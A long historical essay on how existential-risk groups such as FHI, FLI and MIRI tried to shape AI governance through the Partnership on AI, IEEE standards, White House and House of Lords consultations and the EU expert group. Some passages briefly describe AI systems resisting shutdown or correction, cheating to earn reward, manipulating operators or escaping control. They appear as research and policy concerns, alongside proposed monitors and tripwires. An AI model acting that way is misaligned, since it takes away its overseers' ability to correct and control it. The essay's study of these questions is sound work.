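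FHI's role in the safety-critical group is much harder to establish. PAI publishes its members' names but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to a policy paper, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. PAI's timeline credits the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS for work on manipulated media but does not mention FHI, FLI, CFI or CHAI. The two products most relevant to their concerns are a benchmark for safe behaviour and a set of norms for publishing research.

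### The SafeLife benchmark

In September 2018 PAI appointed Peter Eckersley as its director of research. At the end of 2019 he and his PAI colleague Carroll Wainwright published *SafeLife 1.0*, a test of whether a system does needless damage while carrying out a task.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and co-authors, gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and nobody told it not to. Listing everything a robot should leave alone is impossible, so researchers look for ways to make it cautious in general. The same flaw would be far more dangerous in a very powerful system, which is why people worried about existential risk study it.

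SafeLife is built on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Each cell is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some patterns never change, others move or grow, and changing a single cell can destroy a stable pattern some distance away. The grid is well suited to studying side effects because small actions can have large consequences that are hard to foresee.

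In Wainwright and Eckersley's version, a software agent moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing unwanted ones. It neither gains nor loses points for disturbing other patterns, which are unrelated to the task. Its separate safety score is based on comparing the grid after it has acted with the grid as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. A computer generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing them.

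Agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning method did their tasks well but caused large side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley presented this as a baseline for others to improve on. Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli improved on it in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) by penalizing an agent for actions that changed its ability to pursue a second, randomly generated goal. The agent completed its tasks with fewer side effects.

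SafeLife is the PAI product closest to FHI's research interests, but both its authors worked for PAI. Eckersley's attendance at FLI's 2019 meeting in Puerto Rico is evidence of contact with the existential-risk organizations, but it does not show that any of them helped design the benchmark. The research question was in wide circulation by then, so he did not need FHI or FLI to introduce him to it.

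### Publication norms after GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers praised the caution, while others thought it exaggerated the danger and made the work hard to check.

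PAI examined when researchers should withhold research, and this work led to *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The paper recommended that researchers be open about the possible harms of their work, that heads of laboratories review those harms earlier in a project, and that conferences and journals consider them when judging papers. PAI could not enforce these recommendations.

Meta, formerly Facebook, cited these norms in 2022 when it released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. By the four-step test of influence, this is a better result than most, because a company acted and named its source. But it was an odd outcome, because the debate began with a laboratory withholding a model, and Meta used the norms to explain why it was publishing so much, including its engineers' notes from training. Meta did limit access to the largest model to approved researchers.

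Existential-risk organizations took part in this debate, though the clearest evidence comes from outside PAI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which FHI and CSER published with OpenAI and others in 2018, suggested assessing the risks of some research before publication and sharing certain results less widely. Miles Brundage, its lead author, then moved from FHI to OpenAI, where he worked on the release of GPT-2. FHI therefore probably influenced PAI's agenda more through a former employee at OpenAI, another PAI member, than through its own membership.

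### Access Now resigns

The sharpest public test of what membership was worth came from Access Now, an international digital rights group whose concerns were quite different from those of the existential-risk organizations. It joined in May 2019 as one of nine new partners. In the post announcing this, *Artificial intelligence*, it was already wary, calling ethical principles a first step that needed to be backed by binding safeguards. It resigned in October 2020.

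In its letter to PAI's leaders, Access Now gave three main reasons for resigning. It said that civil society's role in PAI was shrinking, and that it had not found that PAI changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. It also said that the members disagreed so deeply that their joint work was of little use to a group with firm positions. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect PAI ever to support one.

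PAI published an educational resource on facial recognition that took no side. Two of its founders, Amazon and Microsoft, sold the technology, while the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also members, had led or supported campaigns for bans, so PAI could hardly take a position without angering some of its members.

Lyons responded in an interview with VentureBeat, saying that changing an industry's behaviour takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She pointed to Facebook and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also said that PAI's work on fairness had influenced how some companies dealt with the subject internally, but declined to name all of those involved. On facial recognition, she said that PAI decides case by case where it can have the most effect.

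Lyons's point about time was reasonable in 2020. The unnamed companies are a weaker defence, because outsiders cannot check them. PAI did take sides on other subjects. It opposed using algorithms to decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial, and criticized a tool that the US Bureau of Prisons used to choose which prisoners to release during the pandemic. PAI may have been bolder where its founders had less to lose, though two cases are too few to prove it. Lyons also confirmed that PAI had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. The week before, a committee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all founders of PAI, were monopolies.

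Access Now's complaint applies only partly to the existential-risk organizations. Access Now had joined to change what companies did, and could compare their conduct before and after. FHI and CFI had asked for allies and collaborations, which members can get from meetings even if no company changes its conduct. CFI and CHAI were still members years after Access Now left. But FHI joined PAI out of a concern that was also about company conduct, since a laboratory in a race has to choose to slow down. The record contains no example of a company changing its safety practice because FHI, FLI, CFI or CHAI asked it to through PAI.

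### The Partnership in 2025 and 2026

PAI has since grown and now covers more subjects. It had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 24* (2025). *PAI Welcomes New Global Partners* records that The Future Society, one of the allied bodies, has joined. In October 2025 PAI admitted ten more partners, including South Korea's AI Safety Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who now warns that people could lose control of AI. Mila is a large research centre with many interests, so its membership does not show that PAI shares his view.

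On its website, PAI also renamed the pillar that FHI chose. The menu listed "Safety-Critical AI" in July 2025 and "AI Safety", the term that people concerned with advanced systems mostly use, by October. PAI's work on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, matters more than the new label. In 2025 it published a paper on detecting an agent's failures while it is running and two on governing agents. In 2023 it had already issued guidance on the safe release of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products.

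This work is closer to long-term concerns than anything PAI did before 2020, because an agent that fails unnoticed is a mild form of the loss of control that FHI worried about. PAI also helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers loss of control among other severe risks. PAI's timeline does not specify which part of the code it worked on.

The rest of PAI's programme, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, includes new work on how AI affects human connection and trust, and on how companies report the effects of their systems. Its posts in early 2026 covered chatbots as therapists, transparency and independent assurance of AI systems. In April PAI admitted the Windfall Trust, which wants the economic gains from advanced AI to be shared widely. That aim is close to the Asilomar principle on shared prosperity, though the Trust's stated concern is jobs,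 incomes and institutions. PAI's strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 focuses on trust in the companies that make and supply AI, with particular attention to human connection, wellbeing and shared prosperity.

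## Seats on technical standards committees

Volunteers write the text at a standards body, whereas members of the Partnership on AI relied on its staff to write its papers. At the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) led a committee on advanced AI and helped write its chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE's guide to the ethics of AI. The chapter appeared in the 2016 and 2017 drafts but not in the 2019 first edition.

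### From volunteers' drafts to a standard

A technical standard sets out an agreed way to make, measure or manage something. IEEE's Standards Association, for example, wrote the specifications for Ethernet and Wi-Fi. To start an IEEE standard, somebody proposes a project and the association's board approves it. A working group of volunteers then writes a draft, and a wider group of interested people votes on it. The draft passes if at least 75% of that group return a ballot and at least 75% of the votes are in favour. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), national bodies such as the British Standards Institution nominate the experts who write a draft, and later vote on it.

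Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford, explained why one researcher can have a lot of influence in standards bodies. These bodies expect people to give technical reasons for their proposals, which gives someone who knows the subject an advantage over a diplomat following a ministry's instructions. Consensus does not require unanimity, and small changes to the wording are often enough to reach it. UN expert groups, by contrast, produce only advice, and a witness before a parliament has little say over the final law.

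Newcomers also had more influence because few rivals took part. Of the leading AI organizations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that contributes to ISO and IEC's work on AI, and none sat on the British one. But Cihon conceded that technical reasoning does not make standards apolitical, because several sound versions of a standard can favour different companies. Newcomers also need money, up-to-date information and knowledge of the procedures, and he thought AI researchers lacked the last two.

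The IEEE Global Initiative produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, which is not itself a standard. IEEE (2018) describes the Initiative as a programme formally established in April 2016 under the IEEE board that supervises standards. The Initiative gathered expert advice and suggested subjects for standards. Some members joined by invitation, including Winfield (2016), who recalled in a blog post also titled *Ethically Aligned Design* that he accepted eagerly and became co-chair of the committee on general principles.

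For the first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), each committee wrote its own chapter as a series of issues, each with background and "candidate recommendations". The public had until 6 March 2017 to comment by email. The committees and the participants in a meeting in Austin, Texas, that June would then consider which comments to use in the next draft. IEEE received over 200 pages of comments on the work of about 100 experts. Outsiders could therefore object to a chapter, but its committee wrote it and had much of the say over how it changed.

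### Six people write about superintelligence

The committee on the "safety and beneficence" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence was the smallest of the eight that wrote chapters. IEEE lists its members as of 13 December 2016:

| Member | Post at the time |
|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon (co-chair) | Chief operating officer, MIRI |
| Richard Mallah (co-chair) | Director of AI projects, FLI; also at the software company Cambridge Semantics |
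| Carrick Flynn | Research assistant, Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) |
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student, University of California, Berkeley |
| Bart Selman | Professor of computer science, Cornell University |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Associate professor, University of Louisville |

Both chairs and half of the members worked for existential-risk organizations. Yampolskiy also advised MIRI. At Asilomar a few weeks later, a similar group had to put each principle to about 150 participants for approval.

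The committee's sources were just as concentrated. By a count of the chapter's notes, committee members or people from FHI and MIRI wrote or co-wrote 14 of the 18 books, papers and essays cited. The count leaves out Wikipedia articles, a news story and a website.

People concerned about existential risk also sat on other committees. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Huw Price, all linked to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, helped write the general principles. Jaan Tallinn and Bourgon worked on embedding human values in machines, and Miles Brundage of FHI worked on law. Mallah chaired the committee on autonomous weapons. They were a small minority on the larger committees, and the lists do not show what each member contributed.

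### What the committee recommended

The chapter's first two issues are technical. The committee started from the problem that a system given a slightly wrong goal may pursue it in harmful ways, which matters more as the system becomes more capable. It asked every AI research team to work towards five goals:

1. Contribute to research on known safety problems, such as those in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano had co-written.
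2. Make systems transparent enough for their operators to understand how they reason.
3. Build secure environments for developing and testing systems that might be unsafe.
4. Make sure that systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar situations or a sudden jump in their own abilities.
5. Keep systems "corrigible", meaning that they let their operators shut them down or modify them, and help if necessary.

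The committee also warned that teams might not be able to add safety at the end. Its example was the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the length at the start. This saved memory but made it easy for a program to run past the space reserved for the text, a flaw attackers still exploit. By the same reasoning, a laboratory should choose a development method that makes a system easy to align with its operators' interests from the beginning. Boxes, tripwires and monitors should be a backup, since a system that would manipulate its operators if it could reach them is not, on this view, safe by design.

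The other two issues concern how laboratories behave. The committee recommended review boards of impartial experts for projects on very capable systems. A board would follow a project from its start and decide in advance which events should trigger a special review, such as a system greatly exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. The committee also said that researchers should share safety work openly and be able to tell the wider field, without fear of retribution, that their laboratory was cutting corners. It was less sure about openness for other research, and cited Nick Bostrom's work on the risks of openness.

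Its last recommendation, taken from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a page reference, asked researchers to accept his norm that superintelligence should serve humanity as a whole. Less than a month later, participants at Asilomar approved nearly the same words as principle 23, so the book is probably the source of both.

Few other texts of the period contain a sentence that can be traced so clearly to an existential-risk organization. This is weaker evidence of influence than it appears, though, because the people who adopted Bostrom's words already shared his concerns. IEEE itself did not adopt them, and said in its summary of the second draft that the recommendations were the informed opinions of committee members and did not represent its own position.

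### Three editions

The chapter lasted through one revision:

| Edition | Chapter on AGI and superintelligence | Formal standards projects |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, December 2016 | Fourth of eight chapters | 3 |
| Second draft, December 2017 | Still the fourth chapter, with a reworded first issue | 11 |
| First edition, 2019 | None | 14, as of January 2019 |

In 2016 the first issue measured a system's capability by its ability to "optimize more complex objective functions" with greater autonomy in more domains. An outline of the second draft by Explore AI Ethics (2017) mentions only the ability to perform with greater autonomy in more domains. The committee had dropped the specialist phrase about optimization and kept the warning in words an ordinary engineer could follow.

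The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* was a much larger undertaking. Tech Monitor reported that it ran to 294 pages and set out eight general principles, and that IEEE said it had involved thousands of experts and three years of work. Its chapters cover general principles, classical ethics, wellbeing, emotional computing, personal data, design methods, sustainable development, embedding values, policy and law. None is about AGI or superintelligence. The general principles include transparency, accountability and awareness of misuse, which overlap with the committee's concerns, but they do not include loss of control.

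The committee had written advice for a handful of laboratories, and much of it called for research that nobody had finished. That made the advice hard to turn into requirements an engineer could check, which may be why IEEE dropped the chapter. Controversy may also have been a reason, since IEEE dropped the chapter on autonomous weapons too, but both explanations are guesses.

### Cihon's case for standards

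*Standards for AI Governance*, by Cihon, came out in April 2019 with funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research in this field. Cihon used "advanced AI" to mean systems much more capable than those of 2019 but well short of AGI. He worried that countries competing for AI companies would relax their rules, and that laboratories racing each other would neglect safety. He thought global rules could help with both problems, and that existing standards bodies could produce them sooner than a new institution.

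Standards could spread safe practices, and a laboratory that publicly committed to a standard would give its rivals some assurance about its conduct without revealing its research. Standards would also make AI development more efficient, which is a problem for anyone worried about an AI race. He argued that work on standards would bring this efficiency whether or not people concerned about safety took part, so they might as well help write them.

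The argument depends on why companies follow standards. They adopt a Wi-Fi standard willingly because a device that cannot connect is useless. A pollution standard costs a company money and mostly benefits other people, so someone else has to supply the incentive. ISO's environmental management standard shows that this can work up to a point. By 2017 auditors had issued over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per site. Cihon admitted that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems.

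Safety in basic AI research is even harder to standardise, because there are no customers to demand certification. World Trade Organization rules push governments to base regulations on international standards, but they apply to products and the processes for making them, not to basic research. The report's main legal mechanism therefore did not cover the activity that most worried its author. He recognised this, and said that a safety standard for basic research would need a concerted effort by AI researchers.

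He described two standards that might be worth the effort. The first was a safety procedure requiring researchers to record, before starting a project, exactly what the system should do, how they had made it robust, and how they would check its behaviour. Later versions could sort projects by risk and require outside certification, perhaps with real-time monitoring of how researchers used large amounts of computing hardware. The second was a common way of measuring what an AI system can do, which governments could use in agreements, much as ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gases support the Paris climate agreement.

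In the meantime he wanted researchers to join the work already under way. He expected SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, to matter more in the long run. Governments had written ISO standards into law, and he could find no such case for IEEE. But IEEE was further ahead and much easier to join, since a volunteer only had to contact a working group. He singled out IEEE's projects on transparency (P7001) and fail-safe design (P7009), and SC 42's report on the robustness of neural networks. He also suggested that the Partnership on AI become an official liaison to SC 42, which would let it propose standards, comment on drafts and nominate experts, but not vote.

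There is more evidence that people repeated this advice than that they followed it. Cihon (2019) made the case again that July in *AI & Global Governance*, written for the United Nations University. FHI and FLI used his point about basic research in joint evidence to the American standards agency, NIST. Interest then seems to have faded. A commenter on *How Technical Safety Standards Could Promote TAI Safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, had seen little on standards in that community since Cihon's report. Effective altruism is a charitable movement with close ties to several of these organizations. One reader's impression is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

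### The IEEE 7000 series and ISO/IEC standards

IEEE began its ethics standards, the 7000 series, alongside *Ethically Aligned Design*. Raja Chatila, who chaired the executive committee of the IEEE Global Initiative, presented the growing number of standards projects as proof of the Initiative's practical influence. There were seven by the time of his *IEEE Global Initiative Aims to Advance Ethical Design of AI*. None of the 14 projects that Cihon listed in January 2019 was about AGI.

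The two projects he recommended come closest to the committee's goals, but it is doubtful that the committee played a part in them. IEEE had already approved the transparency project when the first draft appeared, and Winfield's committee on general principles also raised transparency as an issue. The project on fail-safe design followed in July 2017, seven months after the committee had asked for systems that fail gracefully. That timing is consistent with the committee's influence, but engineers were designing machines to fail safely long before anyone worried about superintelligence.

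Both projects became standards, IEEE 7001 in 2021 and IEEE 7009 in 2024. IEEE 7001 grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, such as users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. The committee had wanted a more demanding requirement, that developers understand a system well enough to know it will not fail dangerously when its abilities or surroundings change.

In 2022, ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000, on handling ethical concerns during design, as a joint standard. Cihon had recommended this route, though IEEE had used it before. SC 42 published its report on the robustness of neural networks in 2021, but a technical report sets no requirements. In 2023 the same committee produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. This resembles the certification Cihon had in mind, but the standard covers an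 organization's general procedures and sets no test for dangerous capabilities. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still cites his 2019 finding that international work on AI standards concentrates on market efficiency and ethics.

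## Written evidence to national governments

Submitting a document to a government takes less time than serving on a standards committee, which can require years of meetings. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded to a White House call for comments on AI. Officials published the responses, so anyone can compare the groups' requests with what the government later wrote.

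In Britain, a parliamentary committee publishes its questions and a deadline, and anyone may answer in writing. The committee questions some people in person, then writes a report with recommendations, and ministers reply. A submission can fail at several points, since the committee may not call its author, may leave its ideas out of the report, or may adopt a recommendation that ministers then refuse. The White House process was shorter because officials both collected the comments and wrote the report.

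### The call and the people who answered it

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 27 June 2016. The third of its eleven topics was "the safety and control issues for AI". Respondents had until 22 July to submit up to 2,000 words. OSTP chose no witnesses, but it co-hosted a series of public workshops, including one on safety and control. MIRI attended that workshop, according to a newsletter on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website. MIRI (2016) lists Dario Amodei and FLI's Richard Mallah among the speakers at the June safety and control event.

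OSTP received 161 replies to its call, and two of its officials, Felten and Lyons (2016), announced the publication of the replies on 6 September. Lyons, the call's named contact, later ran the Partnership on AI.

Anybody could reply, and the collection is very mixed. A truck driver warned that automation would take his job. Another respondent's entire answer was "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. FHI's reply is number 97, just before DeepMind's. At least six came from people at existential-risk organizations, and OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reproduces them with the rest:

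| Reply | Respondent | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | Andrew Critch, MIRI | Train AI researchers to search for ways their systems could fail |
| 95 | Richard Mallah, FLI | Spend at least 5% of AI funding on safety and related work |
| 97 | Nick Bostrom, FHI | Fund technical safety research and consult the groups that study long-term risk |
| 124 | Huw Price, University of Cambridge | Think seriously about whether very intelligent machines would do good or harm |
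| 136 | Nate Soares, MIRI | Support technical research on safety and control, and avoid broad regulation |
| 149 | Anthony Aguirre, FLI | A fuller version of reply 95, with the same 5% target |

Price was a founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) but replied under the university's name. He quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had guessed that an "ultraintelligent" machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes. Good added that the sign was uncertain, so the effect could just as well be a loss.

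### What the groups asked for

Soares's reply for MIRI gave the clearest account of the worry, which was that a system would pursue its programmed goal too well when that goal was not quite what people wanted. It told officials to forget the Hollywood story of a machine that becomes conscious and rebels. The reply quoted Stuart Russell, who put the problem mathematically. Suppose a system can change *n* variables, but its goal depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system has no reason to keep the others at sensible values, and will often push them to extremes if that helps with the goal even slightly. For instance, a delivery program told only to save time would burn any amount of fuel to arrive a second earlier.

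MIRI compared this to writing a tax code. Lawmakers struggle to write rules that people cannot exploit, even though most taxpayers have some goodwill and common sense, and an AI system might have neither. It recommended three kinds of research:

- ways to specify goals that match what the operators intend;
- ways to make systems pursue those goals reliably;
- ways to make systems tolerate design errors, such as a goal that gives a system no incentive either to cause or to prevent its own shutdown.

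FHI listed four research topics that it called "shovel ready": overseeing systems that receive little feedback, building systems that do not resist interruption, building systems that do not cheat to earn their reward, and building systems that learn what people want from their behaviour. It also asked that a new federal subcommittee on AI consult groups with experience of assessing risk, and suggested Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and institutes like itself. This was sensible advice, since few other people studied the subject, but FHI was also recommending organizations it was close to, including a grantmaker that would soon fund it.

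FLI and MIRI also used some of the same text. Both warned that developers who feared losing a race would "have more incentives to cut corners on safety and control", and both recommended cooperation, "perhaps through multinational and multicorporate collaborations". One group probably borrowed from the other, or they drafted the passage together. An official who counted these as two independent opinions would have overestimated the support for these views.

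The advice on regulation is surprising, given that MIRI and FLI have since called for a halt to superintelligence. FHI wrote that regulating AI because of long-term concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable", since existing systems were nowhere near powerful enough to threaten society. MIRI recommended against "broad regulatory interventions", citing the uncertainty among experts and the good that AI could do in the near future. FLI asked for an international agreement on autonomous weapons, but for general AI it wanted research funding and cooperation between developers.

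The groups' caution probably made officials more willing to listen to them. Neither FHI's reply nor Soares's mentions human extinction. FHI referred to "serious risks to human society", and Aguirre wrote for FLI that safety would become a question of "existential importance" if AI systems exceeded most human abilities. But apart from money, the groups also asked for little that officials could have refused.

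### The sceptics

Other respondents attacked the idea of superintelligence. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of what AI is. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction and high-school debating clubs. In *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Castro and New (2016) warned against "alarmist narratives" about AI as a threat to humanity.

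The most authoritative sceptics were researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose president had signed FLI's open letter the year before, told OSTP that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. But it also called for a new, publicly funded discipline of AI safety engineering, and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. On that point AAAI went further towards regulation than either FHI or MIRI. Henry Lieberman of MIT called the warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "overblown", but thought research into AI safety made sense.

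Officials could therefore satisfy nearly everyone by supporting safety research and saying little about why it mattered. Google and its sister company X made this easier by praising *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which FHI, FLI and MIRI also recommended.

### What officials wrote in October 2016

The US National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. The report described how self-improving machines might escape human control, leaving people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It attributed the idea to science fiction and to recent statements by "influential industry leaders", but did not mention the groups that had written to officials about it. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

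They concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

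This argument is better than a flat dismissal, but it holds better for some policies than others. Research on making AI reliable is worth funding whether or not advanced AI proves dangerous, while an agreement between laboratories not to race each other mainly helps if it does. FLI and MIRI had both raised the danger of a race, and the officials did not address it in this passage. They did take monitoring seriously, though it too matters most if the fears are right. They asked researchers how the government could recognize that general AI was approaching, and suggested repeated surveys of experts and forecasting tournaments.

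MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) calls the result "very promising" and the policy recommendations on general AI "reasonable". It points out that officials discussed the problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and cited a MIRI paper on famous predictions about AI. The citation shows that officials had come across MIRI's work, though a sceptic could use a paper about past errors in prediction as readily as a believer. The discussion of *Concrete Problems* is weak evidence of MIRI's influence, since Google had also recommended the paper and Amodei, one of its authors, had spoken at the June event. The White House report's executive summary does not include FLI's target of 5%.

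In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted, President Obama also saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. He mentioned having spoken to people like Musk. A famous ally with access to the president may have helped the existential-risk organizations more than six written replies did, though one remark in an interview is weak evidence for that.

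Another respondent, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the officials had been too timid. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a line in the report's summary that compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. He suggested that the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons, and suspected that officials knew this but chose the milder one to avoid alarming the public. The administration left office three months after publishing the report, so it had little time to act on it.

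### The House of Lords inquiry

The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, appointed a committee in June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, in April 2018, and the government replied that June.

The committee proposed five principles for a national code on AI. One states that people should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity. FLI's Asilomar list also has a "Common good" principle, but it covers only superintelligence. Another of the committee's principles would forbid giving AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. This would rule out autonomous weapons and programs that commit fraud, as well as a superintelligence that turned on its makers, so a reader can support it without believing in superintelligence.

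### The Malicious Use report

Two months before the Lords committee reported, FHI, CSER, OpenAI and others published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and had 26 authors. It covered only technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, which excluded superintelligence.

The authors asked how AI would change attackers' work. It could make existing attacks easier to carry out, so that more people could attempt them against more targets. A criminal who writes convincing fraudulent emails by hand can deceive only a few people a day, while a program could write a personal one for each of thousands of victims. AI could also make new kinds of attack possible, and make attacks in general more effective and harder to trace. The authors worked through examples in computer security, physical security and politics,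 such as hacking, drone attacks and propaganda, but did not estimate how likely each scenario was.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four broad recommendations. It urged policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to take the possible misuse of their work seriously and warn the people it might affect. It also recommended that the field borrow good practice from areas with more experience of misuse, such as computer security, and that more kinds of people join the discussion.

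The Lords committee gave similar advice about research, recommending that universities and research councils require applicants for AI grants to show that they had thought about how others might misuse their work. The resemblance is suggestive, but it does not establish where the committee got the idea, because many people were worried about hacking and fraud by 2018.

### Near-term and long-term claims

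Near-term claims gained acceptance more easily. Officials in Washington accepted the case for making existing systems safe but did not base policy on superintelligence. The Lords committee's advice on misuse applied to research that universities were already doing. Officials can use existing powers and budgets to deal with fraudulent emails or unreliable cars, whereas the groups themselves had told the White House that it was too early to regulate for superintelligence.

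Google, AAAI and Lieberman all supported safety research in 2016 for reasons of their own, so the White House might well have endorsed it without hearing from FHI, FLI or MIRI. This makes the three groups' influence hard to measure. Their distinctive claim was that superintelligence already deserved attention, and officials answered that claim directly and mostly rejected it. The groups still kept sending evidence, to the American standards agency NIST and, in 2020, to the European Commission on its White Paper on AI.

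## The European Union's expert group

The European Commission appointed outsiders to write a text on AI for it, whereas American officials in 2016 had collected comments and written their report themselves. In June 2018 the Commission chose 52 people for its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), among them Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Six months later the group published draft ethics guidelines with a passage on long-term concerns, including AI that redesigns itself and drifts from the values its makers gave it. In the final version of April 2019, the group kept a much shorter passage and conceded in a footnote that many people thought such developments unrealistic.

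### Fifty-two members

The Commission has about 700 active expert groups and is free to ignore their advice. It asked the AI group to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI and policy recommendations for governments. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) reports that the members had nine months to finish the guidelines. An expert group on digital change in the labour market also had nine months, but only nine members. Smuha coordinated the AI group for the Commission, so she knows its work well but has a reason to defend it.

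The Commission looked for a balance of gender, age and origin. The members it picked came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. They included people from universities, trade unions, consumer organizations and the companies that would be asked to apply the guidelines voluntarily. Some had already taken part in other bodies. Francesca Rossi of IBM advised FLI, and Raja Chatila was part of the IEEE's ethics initiative.

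The companies' share of the seats drew the most complaints. Klöver and Fanta interviewed members for their press report *No red lines* and counted 23 people from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. They counted 26 with lobbying associations included, which was half the group, and only four experts in ethics. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also lists 26 business representatives, but out of 56 members, with 21 academics, six people from civil society and three public agencies. The higher total probably includes people who joined later. EUobserver also reported that the Commission's internal documents had first provided for more experts from civil society and fewer from companies. The European Trade Union Confederation got in only because one of its member unions gave up a place.

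A Commission spokesperson replied that the members had broad expertise and diverse views, and that the group had few ethicists because it did not work only on ethics. This defence is reasonable for the policy recommendations, which dealt with investment and regulation, but poor for the ethics guidelines.

The group's rules probably mattered as much as its composition. Members adopted texts by consensus and would vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign a text and publish a dissenting opinion instead, though nobody did. Smuha argues that these rules stopped any one set of interests from imposing its views. Consensus does stop one faction from adding a sentence on its own, but it also helps people who want a sentence removed, because a few members can hold up the whole document by threatening to leave. Accounts of the group's two worst disputes, over long-term concerns and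 over "red lines" (uses of AI that Europe should never allow), mention such threats.

### The long-term passage in the draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft listed five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, scoring citizens, autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". In a note above the long-term passage, the group acknowledged that the passage had been "highly controversial" among its members and asked the public for comments.

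In this passage, the experts acknowledged that all existing AI was limited to particular tasks and needed skilled people to set its goals. They added that some longer-term developments might do very great harm, even if they looked very unlikely in 2018. They concluded that people should keep these possibilities in mind and fund efforts to reduce the uncertainty about them. The Asilomar principle on catastrophic risks follows the same reasoning.

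The experts gave three examples and explained each in a footnote:

- **Artificial consciousness.** AI systems with experiences of their own might suffer in large numbers, and might need rights.
- **Artificial moral agents.** If a system reached its own moral judgments and acted on them, it would be harder to hold people responsible for what it did.
- **Self-improving general AI.** A system that kept redesigning itself might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

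The last example was the main concern of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and FLI had covered it in a principle at Asilomar. The other two were much less prominent in these organizations' evidence to governments. They fit the interests of Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind at the University of Mainz who represented the European University Association in the expert group. Klöver and Fanta name him as one of the people behind the passage.

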